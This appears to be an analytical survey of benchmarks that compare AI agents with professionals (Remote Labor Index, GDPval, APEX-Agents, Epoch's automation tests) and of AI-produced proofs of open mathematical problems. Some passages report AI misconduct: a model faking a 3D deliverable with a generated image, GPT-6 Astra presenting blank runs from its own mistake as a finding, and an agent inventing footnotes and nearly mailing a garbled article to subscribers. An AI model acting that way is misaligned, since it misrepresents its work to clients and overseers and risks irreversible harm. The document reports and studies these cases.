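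Evaluators judge whether the AI's deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team first tried scoring each project against a list of requirements, but found that a design could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

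This comparison is not blind. Evaluators know which deliverable is the freelancer's and treat it as the reference, which may make them harder on the AI. The team report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

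In October 2025 the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The project's leaderboard lists Fable 5 at 16.1%, most likely because only one of the two figures includes the ten public projects (38 passes out of 240 make 15.8%, and 37 out of 230 make 16.1%). With so few projects, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current rate is probably higher.

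This rise reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor where the job needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked under these conditions, so the difference between their scores is better evidence of progress in the models, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. A better setup was not enough by itself, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the team had installed more software and considerably extended the time limit.

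The failures can be hard to see at first. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, with a 3D model and photorealistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model itself was a misshapen, untextured block.

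An evaluator can catch that deception only by opening the 3D file, and automated judges go wrong at this step. The Center for AI Safety built a judge from a frontier model and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier systems. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked models in nearly the right order. If the same pattern holds for GDPval-AA, its ranking of models is much more trustworthy than the human-expert ratings it gave in June 2026.

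### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Since the model was the same, the gap comes mostly from the tests and their settings. The largest cause is probably the kind of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, typically delivered as text or Microsoft Office files. Most Remote Labor Index projects require images, video, sound or 3D models, which an agent has to make with specialised programs. Models are much weaker at this than at producing text.

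Neither the Remote Labor Index nor GDPval represents professional work as a whole, because both leave out a great deal. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that an evaluator can inspect in a web browser, which rules out back-end programming, where models are strong. It also leaves out projects that need conversation with a client. GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or contact with other people. GDPval is more informative about accounting, and the Remote Labor Index is more informative about animation.

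The evidence is mixed on whether longer projects explain the lower score. On GDPval, 2025 models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks grew longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success does not fall with the time the professional needed. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The number of separate things that have to go right may matter more. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each of the earbud project's six parts right, independently of the others, it would deliver a complete set only 26% of the time.

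The two benchmarks also use different criteria. Judges on GDPval choose the better of two deliverables, while evaluators on the Remote Labor Index also decide whether a client would accept the work. GDPval's data suggest that acceptance alone is the easier standard. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. The experts judged about 29% of them unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. Their most common judgment was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred the model's version. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if those ratings are typical, only about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use. It would therefore have scored higher on GDPval if judges had decided only whether its work was acceptable. The Remote Labor Index is stricter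 because the AI's work must be acceptable and also satisfy the brief as well as a freelancer's finished work does, and the evaluator knows which work is the professional's.

Both benchmarks compare the AI's work on each task with one deliverable by one experienced professional, who may have had an off day and was not chosen as a leader of the field, so neither measures top-level performance. If a model's memo is better than 84.9% of those that professionals in the field would write, its chance of being better than all of five memos by different professionals is 0.849 to the fifth power, or 44%. For a memo better than 74%, the chance is 22%. A firm that can choose the best of five drafts, or hire the person who usually writes the best one, sets a much higher standard than GDPval does.

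Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful in practice, but mainly as help with separate tasks. They think that even if models scored nearly perfectly, people would still plan the work, assign it and check the results, much as programmers now do with coding agents. It therefore matters how much work the checking takes.

### Trying the model first

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if an expert tried the model before doing a task by hand. The expert asks the model for the deliverable, reviews it and, if it is not good enough, does the whole task without AI. The expected time is

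T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time the expert spends reviewing, H the time the expert would need to do the task, and w the share of deliverables that the expert accepts.

Suppose that the model takes 5 minutes, the review takes 100 and the task takes 400 by hand. If the expert accepts 40% of the model's work, the expected time is 5 + 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 345 minutes, a saving of 55 minutes. The result depends heavily on w:

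| Share accepted (w) | Expected time | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 425 minutes | 0.94 times |
| 40% | 345 minutes | 1.16 times |
| 60% | 265 minutes | 1.51 times |
| 85% | 165 minutes | 2.42 times |
| 100% | 105 minutes | 3.81 times |

The expert breaks even when w is 26%, because the 105 minutes spent on the model then equal the time it saves. Below that, trying the model first wastes time. Even a model that never fails would make the expert less than four times as fast, since reviewing its work still takes 100 minutes.

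The 220 public tasks took an average of 404 minutes to do by hand, and the review took an average of 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its deliverables 90 times as fast as the professionals, but with a w of 39.0%, an expert using it would work only 1.12 times as fast as by hand. With GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the expert would work at 0.87 times the normal speed. If GPT-5.5 took as long as GPT-5 and experts accepted 84.9% of its work, the expert would work about 2.3 times as fast as by hand, according to the same formula.

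An expert can also ask the model again after a failure. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the expert never gives up, the expected time is (M + R)/w. With GPT-5, the expert would work at 1.39 times the normal speed. The real speed could be higher, because the expert can improve the request and will review faster the second time, or lower, because a model that fails for lack of some ability is likely to fail again.

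By this formula, trying AI first could save time on long projects even when its success rate is low. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5's work passes 15.8% of the time and the average project takes 28.9 hours, so the expected saving is about 4.6 hours. A freelancer who could set up the job and reliably judge the result in less time than that would, on average, save time by trying Fable 5 first.

These figures are calculations, and nobody timed experts working this way. The team used the professionals' own reports of how long tasks took, which other experts checked. For w, the team used how often judges rated the model's deliverable better than the human one, which differs from how often an expert would accept the model's deliverable. Many losing deliverables were usable, and an expert could repair one without starting again, so the real saving could be larger. It could also be smaller, because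 an expert at work would not have a professional's finished version for comparison and may miss errors that were obvious to the judges. The estimate does not account for serious mistakes that get through.

The formula also assumes that the expert always knows which deliverables to accept, although people often misjudge when to trust AI. Only randomised trials that measure both the time experts take and the quality of their work can show how much of the calculated gain is real.

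## Professional tasks scored against a rubric

A blind comparison shows which of two deliverables an expert prefers, but gives only a rough idea of what the worse one lacks. Many researchers therefore score professional tasks with a rubric, a list of expert-written criteria that a deliverable earns marks for meeting. For a tax memo about selling a flat, the criteria might include stating the taxable gain and the applicable rate, and warning about a deadline.

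Once a rubric exists, researchers can score any number of models against it without paying professionals to do each task again. As a result, most rubric tests measure AI alone and have no unaided expert's score for comparison. A model that meets only 65% of the rubric's points may still do the tasks as well as professionals do, or better.

### Writing the list and giving the marks

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI, describe a typical procedure in *APEX-Agents*. An expert writes a task, produces an ideal answer and lists what any complete answer must contain, as short statements that a marker can judge true or false. The expert marks the ideal answer to make sure it earns every point, and other experts review the task.

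Rubrics differ greatly in length. APEX-Agents has about four points per task, all of them essential. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes FrontierFinance, a test of investment research with 11,543 points for 220 questions, or about 52 each. Long rubrics mix essential points with useful extras, so some researchers sort the points by importance. The freelance marketplace Upwork did this for 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Expert freelancers sorted the points into critical, important, optional and pitfall, and a job counted as complete only if it met every critical and important point.

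Either people or another model can score the work. Human experts are slow, so large tests mostly use a model, which is given the task, the deliverable and one rubric point at a time. Vidgen and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 747 such decisions that experts had made independently, and it agreed with 98.5% of them. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index was far less reliable, passing almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. This is probably because it is much easier to decide whether a message gives the correct ratio than whether a client would accept a 3D model.

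### A 90% average with no usable work

Researchers can summarise the marks as an average score, the mean share of points met, or as a full-pass rate, the share of tasks where the deliverable met every point. The two measures can differ widely.

Suppose two AI systems each write ten tax memos, and a rubric lists ten essential points for each memo. System A gets the filing date wrong in every memo and everything else right. System B writes nine perfect memos and a worthless one.

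| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Points met | 9 of 10 in every memo | 10 of 10 in nine memos, none in the other |
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Full-pass rate | 0% | 90% |

A firm that sent out System A's memos unchecked would give every client the wrong date. A tax lawyer who knew about the fault could correct each memo in a minute, so the memos could still be valuable to an expert using AI. The full-pass rate is the better measure of AI alone if every point on the list is essential.

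Each extra rubric point makes a full pass harder, as with the six parts of the earbud project. If errors are independent, a system that is 90% accurate on each of ten points passes about 35% of tasks. It would need to be about 99% accurate on each point to pass 90% of tasks.

### APEX-Agents

The tasks in APEX-Agents come from 33 simulated projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. For each project, a team of professionals spent five to ten days doing the work in roles such as partner and analyst, with one of them playing the client. The projects produced an average of 166 files each, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. Experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that an agent must complete using those files and ordinary office software.

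In one of the shortest tasks, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a separate set of accounts. This task and most of the others need only a written reply, but 58 require the agent to create or edit a file. The experts estimated that a professional would need an average of 1.8 hours per task.

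In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest full-pass rate at 24.0% (95% confidence interval 20.7% to 27.3%), followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%. These models are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer scores also need careful interpretation because the public leaderboard now runs models at maximum reasoning effort with updated software. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on the same tasks at default effort and states that its absolute scores are not comparable with the leaderboard's.

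Gemini 3 Flash's average score was 39.5%, well above its pass rate. The model met none of the rubric's points in 40.3% of its runs and earned partial credit in 32.6%. For the average to be 39.5%, the partly successful runs must have met only about half their points. This suggests that few were near misses, and an editor who received the output of one would have had a lot left to do.

The models were also inconsistent across the eight attempts each made at every task. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 11.0% on all eight attempts. Running the model repeatedly would therefore help a great deal, but only if the user could recognise a correct answer.

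The tasks are probably harder for AI than a random sample of the same professionals' work. The experts who wrote them could see how GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro performed and make the tasks harder. Mercor's earlier test, APEX (2025), gave the model the material it needed, and GPT-5 had the highest average score, about 64%. On APEX-Agents, which places the model in a simulated office, GPT-5 averaged 32.9% and fully passed 18.3% of tasks. The two tests' tasks differ in other ways too, but much of the difficulty appears to come from finding the right information among a project's files.

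### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of work. It groups occupations that use similar software into 55 fields, from manufacturing and architecture to law and education, and excludes occupations whose main work is physical. More than 250 specialists contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, but the published results come from a public set of 152.

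A task has to be a whole piece of work with an outcome that someone can check. In video editing, for example, the team consider applying a colour filter too small a job. Moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is suitable because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out, place it in the new scene and match the colours. The team also reject any task that can be marked only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

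A program marks most tasks in two stages. It first checks a basic requirement, such as whether a cutting tool would collide with the part it is shaping. Work that fails this check scores zero. If the work passes, the program measures its quality, for instance by how closely the finished surface matches the expert's. A minority of tasks, such as those involving video, need a model as judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

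In June 2026 GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex software, had the highest full-pass rate, 24.0%. Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 22.0%. With 152 tasks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the difference means little. The results for GPT-5.5 depend heavily on the group of tasks:

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Full-pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
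| Near-Term, the easiest | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum, covering every field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam, the hardest | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. When the team ran GPT-5.5 in their simplified software, its average on the easiest group rose to 67.4%, but its full-pass rate fell to 32.8%.

In September, OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. This is probably an average score, which isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's full-pass rate of 24.0% three months earlier. Weighting GPT-5.5's averages for the three task groups by the number of tasks in each gives an overall average of about 42%, so Astra's score would be 17 points higher. If 59.3% is instead a full-pass rate, the rate more than doubled, and Astra completed about 90 of the 152 tasks, including at least 23 from outside the easiest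 group. A much stronger model could do that, but it would be a remarkable jump from GPT-5.5, which failed every one of the hardest tasks. Astra improved substantially on either reading, but if 59.3% is an average, its full-pass rate is unknown.

Many failures came from not knowing how a profession does its work. Sun and colleagues classified the failed attempts of Claude Opus 4.7 and traced about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. About a third of the public tasks are designed for graphical programs, but agents often improvised scripts instead, which a specialist who knows the standard program would rarely do first.

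### Lawyers under the same marking

Scale AI's *PRBench* (November 2025) tests professional advice in law and finance. 182 professionals wrote its 1,100 tasks and 19,356 rubric points, or nearly 18 per task. At publication, the best average scores on the harder questions were 39% in finance and 37% in law. These are close to Gemini 3 Flash's 39.5% average score on APEX-Agents. Comparing them with Gemini 3 Flash's 24.0% pass rate on that test would make the models look better at giving advice than they were.

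Neither PRBench nor APEX-Agents shows what a practising lawyer would have scored. The testing company Vals AI provided that comparison in its *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), for which lawyers working without AI did the same seven kinds of task as commercial legal AI tools. The rounded scores are averages:

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70% | 95% |
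| Summarising documents | 50% | 77% |
| Analysing transcripts | 54% | 78% |
| Extracting data from documents | 71% | 75% |
| Writing a chronology | 80% | 80% |
| Proposing changes to a contract | 80% | 65% |
| Researching company filings | 70% | 55% |

The best tool beat the lawyers on four tasks, tied on one and lost on two. The best tool could differ from task to task, so a firm that bought only one would do somewhat worse than the scores in the right-hand column. In October 2025 Vals AI ran a second comparison, on legal research. The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the AI products, including ChatGPT, scored 74% to 78%.

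All these tools are now old, and the lawyers were working practitioners, not leaders of the profession. Their scores may be the most useful result. The lawyers earned between 50% and 80% of the marks on routine legal work, so a normal human score on a rubric can be far below 100%. A tool that scored 65% would have beaten them at summarising and lost to them at amending contracts. Readers therefore need a human score on the same task to tell whether a model did better or worse than people.

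### Work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the capability index described earlier, has tested models on its own staff's work. These tests, the Epoch Automation Reports, cover far fewer tasks than APEX-Agents or Agents' Last Exam, but the people who grade the results know exactly what the work is for.

In the first round, in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research project design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

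*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used rubrics containing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with averages of 65%. A manager would have rejected each deliverable or sent it back for revision. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that the models may have earned the easier points, so a 65% score does not mean that the work is 65% of the way to being automated. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

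The worst failure came from a pilot study in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these empty runs as an important finding about what the models could do. A competent researcher who saw that a fifth of the results were blank would first suspect the set-up. An average score is a poor measure of risk because it doesn't separate incomplete reports, which waste some of the reader's time, from reports like this one, which would have left the reader believing something false.

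In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a graph so crowded that the main point was hard to find. An Epoch designer drew a simple, clear chart for the same task. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required them to infer a standard from examples or decide what mattered.

Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for measuring progress, but it also makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work models can do.

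Hong published a second round in November, again with six models graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. Work at that level could be good enough to buy from an outside specialist but still need revision before Epoch would publish it.

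On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters if agents are to check their own work, because a model that cannot recognise a better version may stop revising too early.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

Epoch's tests grew out of a smaller trial by Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). In February 2026, Ho chose three tasks that he or his colleagues had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to complete it. He counted a task as complete only if he would use the result in practice, and none of the three met that standard.

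The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable parameters. Claude Code made a working site that looked impressive, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original's, and the site lacked a feature for comparing scenarios.

For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a forecasting survey, using data that Ho supplied. The first draft had no graphs, omitted some of the survey's questions and offered explanations without evidence. Ho gave about 40 comments over two rounds. The next versions fixed some problems and introduced others, and he concluded that he would rather start from scratch. The many small errors made repairing the draft seem slower than writing a new one, although experts can often save time by repairing a flawed draft.

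The third task was to transfer a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude could not reliably copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, moved the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

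Ho put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for the transfer. He gave even odds of success by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. The later tests don't contradict those low figures. In the November round, no model met the standard for interactive tools or short research reports. But the tests are too different to show how much models improved between February and November. Ho made a yes-or-no judgment on three tasks and allowed comments on one, whereas Hong and colleagues scored single attempts point by point.

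### How much weight the scores can bear

With 11 tasks, luck can make a large difference to Epoch's averages. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average has a standard error of about six points. The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is probably too large to be luck alone, but a five-point gap would mean little. The finding that no model met the standard on any task is firmer, because it does not depend on a small difference between averages.

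Epoch's graders also knew that AI had done the work, and they were judging whether it could replace them or their colleagues. Either could make them stricter. Strictness could easily affect a verdict on a cluttered graph, but hardly the finding that 22% of an experiment's runs were blank. Epoch's decision to hand chart-making over to AI also suggests that its staff will accept AI work when it is good enough. Epoch could resolve the question with little effort by mixing employees' deliverables with the models' and hiding who made them.

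Epoch is one employer with its own preferences, and a different set of tasks can produce a different winner. In the same month that Epoch placed GPT-6.2 Astra well behind Fable 5.2, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra came first on GDPx, a test of 206 tasks. GDPx concentrates on fields such as chip design, biology and trading, where its creators think the most capable models will be worth their cost. They criticise Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields from a list of occupations, because AI affects some parts of the economy far more than others. Their approach is a reasonable way to track the value of leading models, but it makes GDPx less useful for comparing AI with professionals in general. Wide coverage is still rare. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 benchmarks and found that only 208 of 923 American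 occupations had a task with at least five test questions.

A more basic problem is that a rubric contains only what its author thought of. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client called Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that she could claim a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of her gain on either date. It did not warn her that she would lose the exemption if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. This answer would have earned full marks under a rubric that covered only Anna's question. *DAYJOB* specifically tests whether agents spot problems that clients do not know to raise, but its experts still have to foresee each one.

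Because of the same limitation, rubric scores fail to capture the best human work. An adviser who noticed a further saving that the rubric's author had missed would get no points for it. Rubrics are therefore good for detecting incomplete work but poor at measuring top-level performance. In a blind comparison, a judge who recognises an unexpected insight can reward it.

Most rubric tests could be much more informative if their creators also scored the work of professionals without AI. Epoch defines 100% as work that is ready to use, which its own employees may not produce on a first attempt either. Ho says he usually gets many helpful comments when he writes, whereas the models in the October test had one try and no feedback. Vidgen and colleagues came close to measuring human performance. They had experts complete 96 tasks they had not seen before, which took 1.37 hours on average and revealed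 minor faults in about one task in ten. They used the results to check the tasks and the time estimates, but did not report how many of the experts' answers met every rubric criterion.

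## Research results at the top of mathematics and science

In 2026, language models proved many conjectures that the best people in the field had failed to settle. A proof of an open conjecture counts even if its method is unexpected, whereas a rubric may not give credit for an unexpected approach.

Each of these results is like a case report in medicine, which describes what happened to one patient, without a comparison group. An announcement that a model has proved a conjecture describes one success, and no group of mathematicians attempted the problem under the same conditions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, but a single success does not show how often it does so.

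Case reports on famous conjectures have a stronger human baseline than most tests, because the baseline is everyone who has worked on the problem. They include leading specialists who had years to work, could choose any method and could expect lasting fame if they succeeded. The comparison is unequal, however, because the model can draw on everything those specialists published. It also means much less for an obscure problem that only a few people have tried.

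Two laboratories sometimes solved the same problem, which makes luck a less likely explanation. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the conjecture in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The two proofs give different lower bounds on that number, which suggests that their arguments differ too.

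### What a machine-checked proof settles

A computer can check a mathematical proof completely, but it can't do this for most other expert work. The theorem and every step of the proof must be written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from what came before. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem as stated is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

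This matters most when a proof is too long for anyone to read in full. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions that govern how prime numbers are spread out. The formal proof has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish it.

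A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, because a slip in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. This takes far less reading than checking the proof. For example, OpenAI's model had earlier proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in a 199-page paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function.

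A Lean certificate also leaves out who chose the problem, how much help the model had and how many attempts failed. OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about failures when it published 722 papers on 372 open problems on 6 October. Leech and colleagues report that it had given the model about 4,000 problems:

| Outcome | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a result | 372 | 9.3% |
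| The result solves the whole problem | about 234 | 5.9% |
| The result has a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. An earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems the company picks.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about 11 times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000, for each problem on which it published a result. Even the higher figure is much less than a mathematician's annual salary.

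### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave of results. The essay ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in one year. The annual rate was therefore at least 70 times the earlier average.

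Ranking problems by mentions prevents the most obvious bias, which is deciding that a problem was important only after a model has solved it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) considers similar counts, based on existing lists of problems, and calls them a crude metric. Counting papers is hardly better, because submissions in some areas of mathematics have doubled in less than a year and the value of the extra work is difficult to judge.

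The count has several weaknesses. Problems in areas where many people work get more mentions, whether or not they are deep. One result can settle several related problems, as in October, when a single algorithm refuted two famous hypotheses. Ranking by mentions probably also favours problems that stayed open for a long time, because papers kept discussing them, and so understates how many important problems people solved in earlier decades. djbinder credits the recent wave both to AI and to people with heavy AI assistance, so the 32 are not all the work of AI alone.

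None of this is likely to explain a 70-fold increase, and a different ranking also points to a surge. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs and rank them by importance. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release alone included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500.

djbinder found no evidence that models mostly find counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes discover by trying huge numbers of possibilities. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

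### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints. Suppose each town on a map must be given one of several colours, and each road has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find a solution by trying each colour for one town and following the roads. For puzzles in which some rules must fail, the conjecture states that no efficient method can distinguish those where almost all the rules can hold from those where almost none can, provided that P and NP are different, as most researchers assume. If the conjecture is true, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations for many practical optimisation problems.

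OpenAI gave its model the problem, the model found a proof, and Lean checked it. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results in the release came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot see whether the other prompts contained useful hints.

Human specialists were still making progress on the conjecture and might eventually have proved it, but the model did so first. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on 11 September. Three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

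Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read the paper on the day of its release. Her husband published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing an answer with enough redundancy that a checker can detect cheating by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz found neither of the codes that specialists would have expected in the proof, and called the construction "alien craziness".

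She is among the people best qualified to judge the proof's originality, but she gave this opinion within hours, before anyone had fully understood the argument. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) also rates the central device as new. That judgment is based on an AI's reading of the paper and a search of the literature, so it adds only modest support. The proof also relies on an existing theorem, which it can use unchanged because of the new device.

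Moshkovitz was much less impressed by the writing, finding the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what the new device guaranteed, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the text. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the 372 results were yet understood by any human.

Many of the other proofs are less alien. Xie examined 38 of the 372 problems and found that the model often applied established methods where nobody had used them before, and sometimes rediscovered known ideas without citing them. Xie found no new foundational theory on the scale of the greatest human ones. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and calls both solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to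 100+ solutions* (2026).

### 3SUM and shortest paths

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of research had reduced that only by minor factors. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the standard methods take about n³ steps. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

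*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms whose running times have exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead. The result matters because researchers had built a large body of theory on these assumptions.

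According to the paper, Claude discovered the algorithm and verified the main results in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, derived further consequences and made the presentation accessible.

The algorithm multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer matter. It adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, but those failed. This one works because the identity behind Coppersmith's method has a sparse structure that makes many operations unnecessary.

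This case comes closer than the others to comparing the same experts with and without AI. The experts had tried a similar idea before they had Claude's algorithm, and failed. Once they had the algorithm, they produced a stronger and clearer result than Claude's. On this problem, the experts and the AI together did better than either had done alone, although Claude might have made some of the same improvements if asked.

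Earlier human work also made the discovery far more valuable. Researchers had spent decades proving that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, mostly to argue that problems were hard. Because of those proofs, Claude's one algorithm led to faster methods for a long list of problems.

### A short counterexample and a long search

A linear operator transforms the vectors of a space, for example by stretching or rotating them. In a finite-dimensional space with complex numbers, every operator maps at least one line into itself. The invariant subspace problem is a similar question about infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, the setting of quantum mechanics. The question is whether every bounded operator on such a space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

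On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. On that account, people mainly checked a finished argument. Because the paper is short, other specialists can check it line by line. The announcement is only a case report, though, and does not show how many comparable problems the same model failed to solve.

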